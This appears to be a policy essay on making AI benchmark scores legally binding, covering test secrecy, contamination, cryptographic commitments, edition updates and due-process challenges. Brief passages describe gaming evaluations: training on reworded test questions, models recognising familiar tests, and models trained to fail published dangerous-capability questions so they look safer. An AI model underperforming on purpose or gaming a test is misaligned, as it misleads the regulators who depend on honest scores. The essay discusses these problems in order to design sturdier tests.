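Under these cases, an AI regulator that set a pass mark of 90% after trying the test on a dozen models would have to publish the models' results and its testing methods. The FCC case does not settle whether the regulator would also have to publish the questions. The court called its holding narrow and noted that the FCC had claimed no other reason for confidentiality, whereas an AI regulator could claim that publication would ruin the test. It would be safer to split a bank of questions at random, choose the pass mark with one half, publish that half in full, and keep the other half secret for live tests.

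The duty to publish such data may also shrink. Brett Kavanaugh, then an appeals judge and now on the Supreme Court, agreed to the disclosure only because precedent required it. The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs US rulemaking, requires notice of the subject, a chance to comment and a "concise general statement" of the rule's basis. Kavanaugh found nothing in those words about releasing data, and the Supreme Court had told lower courts in 1978 not to invent procedures for agencies. Judge David Tatel gave a stronger basis for the same result. Another part of the act requires courts to review an agency's decision on "the whole record", which they can't do if the agency has removed the unfavourable pages.

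### Who had to accept the unpublished cigarette method

The EU cases concern the text of the test method. The tobacco directive's method for testing cigarettes is set out in ISO standards, which ISO sells. In 2022 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that this unpublished method bound manufacturers, because they could get the official text from their national standards bodies, but did not bind the general public. If the method did not apply to the Dutch foundation, the national court had to judge whether the measurements were suitable for cigarettes smoked as intended.

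The Rotterdam court took up that invitation and ruled that the ISO method did not bind the foundation, and that the method was inconsistent with the directive because smokers block part of the filter. But DutchNews.nl (2022) reported that the court left it to the European Commission to produce a proper method, and said that until then nobody could guarantee that the cigarettes on sale complied.

On appeal, a higher Dutch court asked whether the outcome should change if the foundation had been able to read the standards. The Court of Justice of the European Union answered yes in April 2026, ruling in *Nederlandse Voedsel- en Warenautoriteit and Others* that people who have had access to the official text cannot use the lack of publication to demand a different measurement.

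| Who | Position after the 2022 judgment | Position after the 2026 judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer with access to the official text | Must follow the ISO method | The same |
| Member of the public without access | The ISO method does not apply against them | Not decided, so presumably the same |
| Foundation or person who has had access | The ISO method did not apply, according to the Rotterdam court | Cannot demand another method on the ground that the EU did not publish this one |

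The foundation lost on the point it had argued, but the judgment gave the public a broader right of access to the standards. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes* (2026), the foundation must be able to verify whether cigarettes comply. Access must therefore be "general, effective, without charge and non-discriminatory", and the EU must bear the cost, even where somebody owns rights in the text. CEN and CENELEC (2026), the European standards bodies, welcomed the ruling and stressed that the court had not decided whether copyright in such standards exists.

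An earlier case, *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), concerned harmonised standards, which these bodies write at the Commission's request to support EU laws. Two non-profit groups had asked the Commission for four of them, on toy safety and the release of nickel. The Commission refused, to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. The Court of Justice overturned the refusal because the standards form part of EU law, which gives the public an overriding interest in reading them. The judgment gave the groups access on request but did not require the EU to publish the standards. The EU's AI Act also relies on harmonised standards, so a test procedure in one of them would be hard to keep confidential.

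It is less clear whether the questions count as part of the procedure. The ISO standards specify how the machine smokes cigarettes but not which packets a laboratory buys, and a regulator could argue that test questions are like the packets. The comparison is imperfect because any laboratory can buy cigarettes and repeat the measurement, while an outsider cannot repeat an AI test whose questions are secret. The argument would be stronger if the published method were detailed enough for an outsider to write equivalent questions and get a similar score.

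### What happens once the questions are public

The clearest evidence of contamination comes from writing a new version of a public test and seeing whether scores fall. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, commissioned more than 1,000 new problems to match GSM8K in style and difficulty. Accuracy on the new problems was as much as eight percentage points lower for some models, but the strongest models showed little or no drop. Models that were better at reproducing the original questions tended to lose more, which suggests they had partly memorised them, although the correlation was far from perfect.

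If the pass mark is 90%, a model that would answer 84% of new questions safely could pass by scoring 92% on familiar ones. A guard band calculated only from chance variation would not account for that eight-point difference.

The problem also affects newer, stronger models. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks drawn from public software projects. It had found that leading models, including its own, could reproduce the original programmers' fixes or other details of some tasks from memory. It also found that many of the tasks the models failed had faulty tests.

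These developers may not have cheated, because the test questions were on the internet, where the training data came from. Filtering test questions out of training data is difficult. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang and colleagues (2023) trained a small model on reworded test questions, which a search for matching text would miss. Its scores were similar to those of GPT-4, then the leading model. A legal pass mark would give a less scrupulous developer a reason to do this on purpose. A model can also detect more easily that it is being tested if the questions are familiar from training.

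When a test measures a dangerous ability, the developer wants a low score, so contamination would lower the score instead of raising it. A developer could make its model look safer than it is by training it to refuse the 500 published questions about making a pathogen, or to answer them wrongly, while leaving most of the underlying knowledge intact.

A second problem is that such tests can themselves contain dangerous information. A good question about biological weapons may identify the step where amateurs usually fail, and its answer explains how to get past it. A marking scheme that separates real help from useless help also shows which advice works. WMDP, a public set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions released in 2024, avoids this by asking about knowledge that is related to weapons knowledge or needed before it, and by leaving out the most sensitive items. That made the set safe to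 publish, but a score on it is only a proxy for the ability that worries regulators. The prompts that testers use to get past a model's safeguards are also sensitive, because they would work for anyone until the developer fixed the weakness.

### Aptitude tests and medical admissions

Makers of examinations for people faced the same problem long before, and US courts have taken the test makers' interest in secrecy seriously. Detroit Edison, an electricity company, used aptitude tests to choose workers to maintain the instruments at its power plants. The U.S. Supreme Court noted that the company had "validated" the tests for this job. According to *N.L.R.B. v. Detroit Edison Co*, an earlier appeal ruling, ten workers at one plant applied for six such jobs and none passed. The company gave the jobs to people from other plants who had less seniority but had passed.

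The workers' union wanted to challenge this and asked for the questions and answer sheets. The company was willing to show them to a psychologist of the union's choice, but the National Labor Relations Board ordered it to give them directly to the union, with limits on their use. In *Detroit Edison v. NLRB* (1979), the Supreme Court held that the order did not protect the tests enough. The union had not been a party to the proceedings in which a court would enforce those limits, so it was doubtful that it could be punished for breaking them. No penalty would cover an accidental leak, which was the most likely problem. Workers who had seen the questions could make the tests worthless for later applicants.

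LexPlug's *Detroit Edison Co. v. National Labor Relations Board* summarises the rule as a balance between the union's need for the information and the employer's interest in keeping the test secret. *National Labor Relations Board v. Detroit Edison Company* records that the Sixth Circuit then refused to enforce the order to deliver the tests and answer sheets "directly to the Union". The case gives only limited support for keeping a test secret, because it concerned a private employer's duties under labour law and the union could still get an expert's opinion of the questions.

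In 1979, New York instead passed a law requiring agencies to file their standardised admission tests with the state and let candidates obtain the questions, their own answers and the correct ones. Supporters argued that candidates could then "challenge wrong or biased answers", as Education Week (1990) reported. In 1981, after test makers had begun releasing questions, a 17-year-old in Florida showed that the official answer to a geometry question was wrong. The question asked how many faces remain visible when two pyramids are joined. The examiners had subtracted the two joined faces and got seven, but some of the remaining faces line up to form single flat surfaces, which leaves five. The correction raised the scores of about 240,000 students.

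The Association of American Medical Colleges, which runs the admission test for medical schools, sued to stop the New York law from applying to it. In *Association of American Medical Colleges v. Carey*, it argued that federal copyright law overrode the duty to disclose, and in 1990 the trial judge agreed. The appeals court overturned that ruling in *AAMC v. Cuomo* (1991) because the two sides disputed facts relevant to whether disclosure was a fair use of the questions, including how much it would damage the test's value. The case therefore did not establish a right to keep a test secret, but the association kept its test secret because a temporary order had protected it from the start, according to Education Week (1991). Other test makers, including the sponsors of the SAT, adopted disclosure across the country.

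### Ways of holding a hidden test

A regulator can publish a blueprint of the test and keep the live questions secret. The blueprint would list the subjects, the number of questions on each, the permitted wordings and tools, the grader's instructions and the scoring method, and would include some sample questions. This should satisfy fair notice, because a developer could write a practice test from it and estimate its chance of passing. It would also largely meet the EU's demand for free access to the method. But a developer that fails could not check whether the live questions followed the blueprint or whether the official answers were right.

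The samples can also help the regulator detect whether a model has trained on them, if they are drawn at random from the same bank as the live questions. A model that hasn't should do about equally well on both. Suppose a model gets 95% of 500 published questions right and 90% of 500 hidden ones. The difference has a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, so chance would produce a gap this large in that direction less than once in 500 tests. The regulator would have good reason to suspect that the model had trained on the published questions, and to trust only the hidden score.

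A regulator can use cryptography to prove that nobody changed a hidden test after seeing the results. A hash function calculates a short string of characters, or fingerprint, from any file. Changing one comma in the file changes the fingerprint completely, and nobody can feasibly work back from the fingerprint to the file or find a second file that matches. Before testing starts, the regulator publishes the fingerprint of its questions, answers and marking scheme. If it later shows the file to a court, the court can recalculate the fingerprint and compare it with the published one.

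If the regulator takes a single fingerprint of the whole file, it has to reveal the whole file to prove anything. It can instead fingerprint each question separately, join the fingerprints in pairs, fingerprint each pair, and repeat until one fingerprint remains. For 1,024 questions this takes ten rounds. The regulator can later prove that a disputed question was in the test by showing that question and ten fingerprints, while the other 1,023 questions stay hidden. Before taking any fingerprints, it should attach a long random string to each question so that outsiders can't guess likely questions and check them against the fingerprints.

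The regulator could still have picked unusually hard questions for a developer it disliked. To rule that out, it can commit to a bank of 10,000 questions and choose 1,000 of them after the developer has handed over the model. It makes the choice using a published formula and a random number that neither side controls, such as the result of a later public lottery draw.

These methods give a developer strong evidence of whether the test stayed the same. They don't provide fair notice, because a developer can't learn from a fingerprint what the test will cover. They wouldn't satisfy *Portland Cement* either, because a fingerprint proves that the regulator's data existed but doesn't let anyone see the data and criticise it. They also don't stop a regulator from committing itself to a bad question.

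Releasing the questions after use meets more of the legal demands than anything else short of full publication. A developer can find errors in the official answers, as the student in Florida did, and anyone can rerun the test on the same model. The regulator has to release the questions early enough for the developer to use them before the deadline to sue, or extend that deadline.

Publishing a test means writing new questions for every round, and test makers have complained about this. The president of the College Board, which sponsors the SAT, said that the New York law had "caused us to restrict services" there, according to Education Week (1990). The law partly eases the burden by letting an agency hold back test forms given to no more than 5% of its candidates a year or 5,000 of them, whichever is less. The agency must act on those forms within three years, according to the text published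 by the New York State Senate. In *College Entrance Examination Board v. Pataki*, the College Board proposed to comply for 1995–96 by disclosing three current SAT forms and one older form from a sitting with few candidates.

That exemption would work badly for AI. If a regulator tests 20 models a year, 5% is one model. An examination board can also spread the cost of writing new questions over hundreds of thousands of candidates, while an AI regulator would have to recover it from a few developers. New questions also make scores from different rounds harder to compare, so the regulator would need to reuse some hidden questions in the next round and release them later.

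The remaining option, as in *Detroit Edison*, is to let an independent expert see everything under a duty of secrecy. The expert could check the test a developer failed against the blueprint, re-mark a sample of the answers and look for signs of a leak. To avoid the weakness the Supreme Court found, the duty should bind the expert personally and carry a penalty that a court can enforce. Companies in other fields have used similar arrangements for access to source code.

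Access under seal meets a developer's need to contest its own result, provided that the expert may report enough for the developer to argue its case, such as "eleven of the 40 chemistry questions have wrong answers" rather than just "the test was satisfactory". Sealed access does much less to satisfy the duty to publish the basis of a rule. The judges in the amateur radio case had read the FCC's hidden pages and still ordered the agency to publish them, because disclosure was meant to let the public comment.

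All of these arrangements fail if the questions leak during the test. When a model runs on the developer's computers, each question passes through the developer's systems, which may record it. The regulator can run the model on its own machines, or have the developer turn off logging and let an auditor confirm that it is off. Otherwise, the regulator should assume that it can use a hidden set of questions only once to test that developer's models.

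For most subjects, a regulator could publish a blueprint and a fingerprint of the test, have an expert handle urgent disputes, and release the questions after a year or two. It can never release the most sensitive questions about dangerous knowledge, so for those the public would have to rely on the expert. In the United States, Congress could authorise that secrecy by statute, subject to due process. An EU legislature might have less freedom, because the 2026 cigarette judgment derived the right of free access from the rule of law. The rule of law is a founding value in the EU treaties, which ordinary legislation cannot override. The EU would have to persuade the Court of Justice that the questions are only samples and that the method consists of everything else in the test.

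## Changing the test after the law is passed

A test becomes outdated even if its questions stay secret. Models improve until most of them score near the top, testers find mistakes in the answer key, and the organisation behind the test renames or replaces it. A legislature that makes a score binding therefore needs a lawful way to change the test. It also needs a rule for products that change after they pass.

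### From 5% to 97.6% in fourteen months

FrontierMath is a set of mostly unpublished mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI uses to test models. In July 2025 Epoch added a research-level section, Tier 4. The problem writers, mostly professors and postdocs, typically spent weeks on a small research project and turned the result into a problem whose answer a program can check. The best score at launch was about 5%, according to 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology news site. Epoch had suggested on its page of sample problems that AI might not solve some of them for decades. By September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% and solved the last problem that no earlier model had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, rounds the score to 98% and also uses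 the word "saturated".

Leaked questions don't seem to explain the rise. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to part of it. But Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% on Tier 4, solving 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of the rest.

However, the scores of 5% and 97.6% come from different editions. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that a revision in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Epoch corrected 12 of the 50 problems in Tier 4 and removed seven. If a law had required 90% on the original edition, and the official answers to all 19 of those problems had been wrong, a model that solved every problem correctly would have scored 62% and failed.

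Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists smaller changes that Epoch had already made. In November 2025 it raised the token limit tenfold because models were increasingly running out, and reran a selection of recent strong models. In January 2026 it found a faulty grader for one Tier 4 problem and a faulty question in another. It regraded saved answers to the first problem but had to rerun models on the second, and did so only for those that had scored above 10% on the tier. Rerunning only those models is reasonable for a leaderboard, but a regulator would have to rerun every model whose legal status the correction might change.

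### A saturated test and a lenient pass mark

A saturated test no longer separates the products it is used to compare. Tier 4 now has 41 private problems, so each is worth 2.4 percentage points. GPT-6 Astra's score corresponds to 40 correct answers, and Claude Fable 5's score of 90.2% corresponds to 37. Chance could easily produce a gap of three problems, and a model better than Astra could solve only one more.

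A pass mark has become too lenient when products that meet it are no longer acceptable, even if the test still ranks products well. If the law allows one harmful answer per 1,000 risky requests, a million risky requests a year can produce about 1,000 harmful answers, and a billion can produce about a million. Each harmful answer from a more knowledgeable model may also do more damage. But the pass mark for medicine caps isn't too lenient just because every cap on sale meets it.

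A saturated test can be fixed with harder questions and a lenient one with a stricter pass mark, but changing the questions can also change the strictness by accident. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) gave five AI systems 68 mathematical problems that were still open in August 2026, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra scored 3% and the others scored zero. If a law switched to these problems but kept a required score of 90% from FrontierMath Tier 4, every model would fail. If the law instead restricted models that scored above 90%, as a law on a dangerous ability might, it would no longer restrict any of them.

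Legislators should expect AI tests to change often. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the methodology page of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, lists nine tests in its current index and fourteen "legacy" tests, including earlier versions of several of the nine.

### Dated editions

A law could require a score on whichever edition of a test is current. This is called automatic incorporation. Static incorporation adopts one edition and ignores later ones. US federal agencies must use the static kind when they give an outside document legal force by citing it in a rule, which is known as incorporation by reference. The Code of Federal Regulations (2018) limits the incorporation to the approved edition and adds, "Future amendments or revisions of the publication are not included." A companion provision, reproduced by CustomsMobile, also requires the agency to state the document's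 title, date and edition. Some states have similar rules, such as the Illinois General Assembly's *Section 20.1 Incorporation by Reference*.

To adopt a new edition of a test, a federal agency generally has to propose a rule, publish the data behind it, take comments and explain its decision. That can easily take more than a year. An agency that had proposed a Tier 4 pass mark in July 2025 might have finished just as the test saturated. Agencies also neglect updates, and some federal workplace safety rules still cite standards from the 1960s.

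A regulator can draw new test questions without amending a dated edition if the edition contains a procedure for writing and drawing questions rather than the questions themselves. Similarly, EPA doesn't need a new rule when a laboratory breeds another generation of water fleas. China's standard uses a loose version of this approach for its monthly question updates. But the procedure has to be detailed enough that two competent teams following it would produce equally difficult tests.

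### Who may make the change

The ban on automatic updates in federal rules binds agencies but not Congress, which could write "the current edition" into a statute. Such a statute would then face limits on delegating power to private bodies. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let a majority of coal producers and miners set binding hours and wages for the rest. Private bodies may advise or do calculations if a public agency keeps the final decision. The court relied on this principle in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), when it upheld a telephone levy that a private company helps to calculate.

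A statute requiring a score on "the current FrontierMath" would be on the wrong side of that line. Under such a statute, Epoch would have changed every developer's legal obligation when it published a new version in June 2026, and one of those developers had paid for the test. A statute could more safely let a public agency adopt Epoch's new edition after examining it. State legislatures have to be careful even with public bodies, because many state courts object to letting a federal agency that the state does not control make future changes. Some courts avoid the problem by reading an undated reference to mean the version in force when the statute was passed.

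Under the EU's founding treaties, the Parliament and the member states must decide the essential elements of a law themselves. They may let the Commission supplement or amend the rest through delegated acts, within stated objectives and limits, and may keep the power to veto those acts. The AI Act, for example, lets the Commission amend its compute threshold for general-purpose models as technology changes.

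When a law relies on a test score, the required level of safety is probably essential, but probably not the wording of the questions. Changes that fall between the two are harder to classify. Three cities, for example, accused the Commission of rewriting an emissions limit by adjusting the test. A private standards body cannot change the test alone. Under the AI Act, a system that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply only once the Commission has published the reference to that standard in the Official Journal.

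### When NIST renamed its test

The 98% mark in Virginia's facial recognition law applied to the Face Recognition Vendor Test, run by a federal agency, NIST. NIST dropped that name little more than a year after the law took effect. Its *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Quality* records the change on 18 August 2023. NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* says the agency "rebranded and split" the programme into one evaluation for recognising people and another for analysing images, without changing how vendors take part. Both accuracy tests that Virginia used went into the evaluation for recognising people, as Biometric Update's *NIST splits FRVT into face biometrics and facial analysis evaluations* reported. Tasks such as estimating age went into the one for analysing images, according to NIST slides published by ICAO, the UN aviation agency.

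Vendors could then no longer meet the literal terms of Virginia's law with new results, because it required them to submit results every year from a test that no longer existed under that name. Officials kept applying the law anyway. Virginia State Police's *2022 Facial Recognition Technology Annual Report* (2024) linked to the renamed evaluation, while the Virginia Department of General Services still used the old name in its June 2025 directive, as did the Code of Virginia until the law expired. A court would probably have sided with the officials, since NIST had kept the procedures and changed the name.

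A change to how the test worked would have been harder to excuse. If NIST had relaxed its default false match rate from one in a million to one in 100,000, algorithms would have missed fewer true pairs and more of them would have reached 98%. Virginia's standard would have dropped without a vote by its legislature. The legislature could have named the test as NIST ran it on a certain date, "or a later NIST test that the Division finds at least as demanding". That wording would have covered the new name and let the state decide whether a changed test was acceptable.

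### Products that change after passing

According to the same State Police report, the agency was using an algorithm called RankOne-014, and routine maintenance updated the algorithms automatically. The police could therefore have been using a version that nobody had checked against the 98% mark. The directive later instructed forces to confirm their version with the vendor, but a force that did so in June could have had a different version by August.

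Under US law, the maker of a medical device ordinarily needs FDA's permission again before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. This is a heavy burden for makers that retrain their software every few months. In December 2022 Congress allowed FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device, so that the maker can make the changes in the plan without another application.

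Under FDA's guidance for devices that use AI, a plan for changes should have three parts. A description lists the specific changes. A protocol explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the software, and test and release each new version, and it states the results each version must achieve. An impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together.

For example, a hypothetical program might flag bleeding in brain scans from two makes of scanner. Its plan might allow the maker to retrain it for a third make and release the new version if it finds at least 92% of bleeds in scans kept out of training and does no worse than before on the first two makes. The maker would need a new review to make the program look for tumours, because that changes its intended use. It would also need one for a significant change outside the plan, a significant departure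 from the protocol, or a substantive rewrite of the plan.

Congress also guarded against a gradual decline in device performance. Many devices reach the market because they are substantially equivalent to an older one. A rival may compare its device only with the version FDA originally authorised, not with one changed under a plan. Otherwise each device could be slightly worse than the last and still pass its comparison.

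AI rules are less precise about which changes trigger new obligations. Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system, such as one used in hiring, needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning an unplanned change that affects its compliance or alters its purpose. For systems that keep learning in use, changes that the provider determined and documented at the first assessment don't count. This resembles the FDA's approach, but for most listed uses the provider assesses its own system, so no authority has to approve the planned changes. China's standard calls for another safety assessment after an important update, and California's 2025 law on frontier models requires a new transparency report for a "substantially modified" version. A developer and a regulator could disagree in good faith about whether an update is important or a version is substantially modified.

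Change control plans suit a program with one job better than a general model, because training a model to write better code may also change how it answers questions about pathogens. A regulator could require a short check after any retraining. Suppose the developer runs 300 fresh questions, drawn from every subject in the full test, before and after the update. If the model's true rate stays at 90%, the score will fall by more than four percentage points only about 5% of the time, so a larger fall could trigger the full test. New tools, a bigger computing budget or weaker safeguards should trigger it too, even without retraining, because they change what users can get out of the model.

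### An update worked through

Suppose a law requires models to answer at least 90% of questions safely on Edition 1 of an official test, and the regulator must revise the test every two years. Between revisions, the regulator may only correct faulty questions and draw new ones under the published rule. One revision could go as follows.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2028 | The regulator publishes the draft procedure for Edition 2 and starts testing the same models on both editions |
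| 1 April 2028 | It publishes the scores and a proposed pass mark, and opens 60 days of comments |
| 1 September 2028 | It adopts Edition 2 as a dated document |
| 1 March 2029 | All new models must take Edition 2 |
| 1 March 2030 | Approvals under Edition 1 lapse unless the model has passed Edition 2 |

The regulator should have outsiders check the draft for errors first. When Epoch reviewed eight benchmarks in October 2026, it graded one as verified and three as flawed. It didn't have enough information to judge the other four (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

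The next step is to run the old and new editions of the test on the same models, with the same elicitation and grader. Without this overlap testing, nobody can separate a change in the models from a change in the test. First Proof (2026), a project that issues mathematics problems in dated batches, reported that OpenAI's model solved seven of ten problems in October, two more than in the previous batch. The model had probably improved, but an easier batch could account for part of the gain, and checking that would require running the older system on the newer problems.

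Suppose 20 models average 92% on Edition 1 with a standard deviation of four percentage points, and 84% on Edition 2 with a standard deviation of six. Examination boards often convert scores with a formula called linear equating:

new mark = new average + (new standard deviation / old standard deviation) × (old mark − old average)

This gives 84 + (6/4) × (90 − 92), or 81%. Subtracting the eight-point difference between the averages would give 82%, which is slightly too strict because scores are more spread out on the new edition. If the two sets of scores correlate at 0.95, the converted mark has a standard error of about half a point with 20 models and about one point with five. A much lower correlation would suggest that the editions measure different things, in which case the regulator should justify a new pass mark from scratch instead of converting the old one.

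Saturation matters here even if the old pass mark still worked. If every model scores about 99% on Edition 1, the old standard deviation is close to zero, and the formula turns tiny differences between models into huge changes in the mark. A new test on which nearly every model scores zero causes the opposite problem. The regulator should therefore revise the test while both editions still separate models, and keep some older, weaker models available so that it always has scores on both sides of the mark. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which puts many benchmarks on a single scale, similarly needs those benchmarks to have some models in common.

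Opponents will point out that the pass mark has dropped from 90% to 81%. The legislature can prepare for this by defining the required level as "as safe as a model that scores 90% on Edition 1". Converting the mark is then a technical step that keeps the required level constant, and anyone can check it using the published scores. If the regulator wants a stricter level because models have become more dangerous, it should propose that separately and give reasons, and in the EU it may have to ask the legislature.

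From September 2028 to March 2029, developers of new models could take either edition, because some will have prepared for the old one. They should have to choose before testing, because trying both and keeping the better result would give a borderline model about a 75% chance of passing.

Models already approved need some protection, because their developers and customers relied on the earlier result. Cars that met the crash standard when they were built may stay on the road indefinitely, but an AI developer can retest a model it hosts far more cheaply than a carmaker can rebuild a car. Letting existing approvals stand for eighteen months after Edition 2 is adopted seems a fair compromise. A major update would end the protection sooner, and the regulator could reopen an approval early only if it had evidence of a serious danger the old edition had missed. The expiry date would have little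 effect on a model whose weights are already public.

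## Challenging a score: retests, hearings and appeals

A developer whose model scores 893 out of 1,000 on a test with a pass mark of 900 may suspect that the questions, the grader, the laboratory or bad luck caused the failure. The developer can sensibly start with the cheap and quick remedies, which are access to the record and a rerun, before turning to an independent expert, a hearing before the agency and finally a court.

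### From the record to the courtroom

Once the developer has the record, it can ask for the saved answers to be marked again, which needs no new run of the model. It will probably want only the 107 failed answers re-marked. Suppose the grader wrongly marked 2% of the answers it passed and 2% of those it failed. Re-marking only the failures would uncover about two mistakes and raise the score to 895. Re-marking everything would also uncover about 18 harmful answers that the grader had passed, and the score would fall to 877. The rule should therefore require a second marking of all the answers or of a random sample.

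A rerun is the right remedy if the laboratory tested the wrong version of the model, or if the developer thinks it was unlucky (in which case the regulator should pool the two results). Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendations for Government Development and Use of Advanced Automated Systems*, propose a stricter standard for government systems that make decisions about individuals, which is that the same inputs should produce the same outputs at the time of the challenge. A language model can seldom meet that standard, because its answers vary. The marking can meet it if the laboratory has kept the answers and the exact version of the grader. A law could reasonably require repeated marking to match exactly, but a repeat of the whole test to agree only statistically.

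If the questions are secret, an independent expert has to inspect them on the developer's behalf. A hearing is for disputes that no measurement can settle, such as whether a tester's rewording of a question stayed within the published limits. Courts usually expect a company to have used the agency's own procedure first, and may refuse to consider an objection the company did not raise there.

### How much procedure is due

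In the United States, the Constitution sets the minimum procedure for such challenges. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the government had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits after officials reviewed his medical reports. He could have a full hearing only afterwards, and claimants typically waited more than a year for the final decision. The Supreme Court held that this was enough. It weighed Eldridge's interest in the payments, the risk of a wrong decision and how far extra safeguards would reduce it, and the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards.

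Eldridge lost partly because an official can assess specialists' reports on paper, without watching a witness testify, and partly because he would receive the missing payments if he won later. The two sides disagreed about how often officials made mistakes. Reviewers had overturned 58.6% of the decisions that claimants appealed to a hearing, but only 3.3% of all decisions.

Ho, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation as Due Process*, argue that nobody can do this weighing for an automated system whose error rate is unknown. They cite Michigan's system for detecting benefit fraud, which accused nearly 40,000 people and was wrong 93% of the time. Michigan's courts found that due process had been violated. But in the federal case officials were not held liable, and much of the argument was about the wording of the notices rather than the design of the system.

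Before a court weighs the competing interests, a developer has to show that it has an interest that due process protects. If a statute requires the regulator to approve every model that reaches 90%, a developer that scores 91% has a claim to approval. If the statute only permits approval, a first-time applicant may have no such claim. A company whose model is already on sale is in a stronger position because the regulator is taking away something the company already has.

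On the first factor, a developer has a better case than Eldridge for an early hearing, because nobody will repay the sales it loses during a wrongful refusal and a year's wait could outlast the model's commercial life. The second factor also favours the developer when the score is close to the mark, since a second marking or a pooled retest is cheap and catches many errors. But the developer can't necessarily insist on live witnesses. Most of the evidence is in logs, which an official can read, and under *Hynson* an agency may refuse a hearing to a company that plainly lacks evidence meeting precise published requirements.

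The third factor depends on whether the model is already in use. If it isn't, the regulator can keep it off the market during a two-week hearing at little risk to the public, so there is no good reason to make the refusal final before the developer has answered. If millions of people are already using the model and a test shows that it can guide a novice through making a pathogen, two weeks may be too long to leave it in use.

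The closest precedent for that second case is *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), in which New York racing officials suspended a trainer for 15 days after a laboratory found a stimulant in his horse's urine. The Supreme Court accepted that they could suspend him before a hearing, because the test result gave them good grounds and the state had to protect the integrity of racing. But the law did not guarantee a prompt hearing afterwards, so a trainer could serve the whole suspension before anyone decided whether it was justified. The court held that this violated due process.

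An AI law could follow the same pattern. The regulator could stop a released model at once if it gave the developer written reasons and the relevant logs. It would then have to hold a hearing within, say, five days and decide within fourteen, or the order would lapse. If the evidence included dangerous or classified details, an expert with security clearance could review them on the developer's behalf.

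### When a low score leads to a fine

A fine raises a separate constitutional question, which is whether the accused has a right to a jury. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, accused the hedge fund manager George Jarkesy of misleading investors, tried the case before its own judge and imposed a $300,000 penalty. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that he was entitled to a jury in a federal court. The Seventh Amendment preserves jury trial in the kinds of suits that English common-law courts once heard. The majority reasoned that those courts imposed money penalties meant to punish, and that the SEC's charge closely resembled common-law fraud.

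The ruling left room for agencies to impose some penalties themselves. In *Atlas Roofing* (1977), the court had allowed an agency to fine employers for breaking workplace safety rules. The *Jarkesy* majority distinguished that case because those rules read like a detailed building code and did not come from the common law. A fine for selling a model that scored 88% when the law required 90% looks more like the fines in *Atlas Roofing*, while a fine for lying to the regulator about the score looks more like the penalty in *Jarkesy*.

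Congress could avoid the doubt by letting the agency decide whether a model may be released but requiring it to sue for any penalty, as NHTSA does with carmakers. A jury could then decide disputed facts, such as which version of the model the laboratory had tested. *Jarkesy* would probably not require a jury for a refusal to allow release, because a refusal is not a monetary penalty.

### Teachers who could not check their scores

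Houston's school district rated teachers with a formula that compared their pupils' progress on tests with that of other pupils. A private company, SAS, owned the formula and kept it secret. The district aimed to remove 85% of the teachers it rated ineffective. The teachers' union and several teachers sued, and in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017) a federal court in Texas ruled on which claims could go to trial.

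The teachers received only limited information about how the company had produced their scores. Their expert had access to far more, but still could not reproduce the scores. The district did not recalculate the scores itself, and it would not promptly correct a mistake in one teacher's score, because doing so meant rerunning the analysis for the whole district and might alter other teachers' scores.

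The judge let the due-process claim go to trial because teachers with a protected interest in their jobs had no meaningful way to check whether their scores were right. He did not order SAS to reveal its trade secrets, but he reasoned that if a public body can't give people a fair process while the formula stays secret, it should stop using the formula for such decisions. The teachers lost a separate claim that the scores measured teaching so badly that using them was irrational, because the constitutional test for irrationality is very lenient and an imperfect measure can meet it.

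The case never reached trial. In October 2017 the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over such scores while the teachers could not verify them, and paid $237,000 towards the union's legal costs. The ruling therefore binds no other court, but it is a warning to an AI regulator that buys its grader from a company. Landau and colleagues recommend that government contracts stop suppliers from using trade secrecy to obstruct a challenge. The grader's owner could agree to confidential inspection before the regulator first relies on the grader.

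A formula that depends on everyone's data would also cause problems for AI evaluations. If the law set the pass mark at the average score of current models, correcting one developer's result would change the mark for all the others, which a fixed mark would avoid.

### Breath tests and their source code

In *State v. Chun* (2008), New Jersey's Supreme Court considered the Alcotest 7110, a machine whose software outsiders had been able to examine. Police used the machine, made by the German company Dräger, to measure alcohol in drivers' breath. A reading of 0.08% was enough to convict. The machine took two breath samples, measured each with infrared light and with a fuel cell, and reported the lowest of the four readings.

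Twenty defendants challenged the machine, and specialists for each side studied its source code. The defence's specialists criticised its style and structure, and an automated check flagged about 19,400 possible errors. The court was not persuaded that untidy code made the results unreliable. But both sides' specialists agreed that one fault was real. When the results from the first two breaths differed too much, the machine needed a third, but the program had not reserved enough memory for the extra result, so the final figure could be wrong.

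The court accepted the machine with conditions. The state had to correct the memory fault and recalculate the results of past three-breath tests using a formula the court supplied. It also had to recalibrate each machine every six months and collect the machines' data in a central database that defendants could use. Before relying on a result in court, prosecutors had to show that the operator was qualified and produce the main calibration documents.

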